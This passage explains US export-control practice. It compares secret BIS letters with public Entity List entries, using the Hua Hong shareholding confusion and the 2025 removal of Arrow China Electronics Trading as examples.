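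In the 1990s the National Association of Manufacturers wanted a single public list for exporters, but secrecy also leaves investors unsure which companies are restricted. In response to the Hua Hong letters, the Prague Security Studies Institute recommended a ban on holding the company's shares, and calculated that BlackRock funds owned 6.11 percent of the stock, worth $1.7 billion. But those shares are in Hua Hong Semiconductor, which does not appear to own either factory. A published Entity List entry would have shown which company BIS meant.

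A listing is less likely than a letter to be reversed suddenly, because removal takes a unanimous committee vote. Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys described in 2025 the lasting effect of sudden reversals on Chinese customers. In November 2025 the committee removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a Chinese unit of the American distributor Arrow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the committee relied on information BIS had received about the company's relationships with other Arrow businesses, and on commitments to improve compliance. BIS published the decision and the reasons for it, but it doesn't have to explain what has changed when it withdraws a letter.
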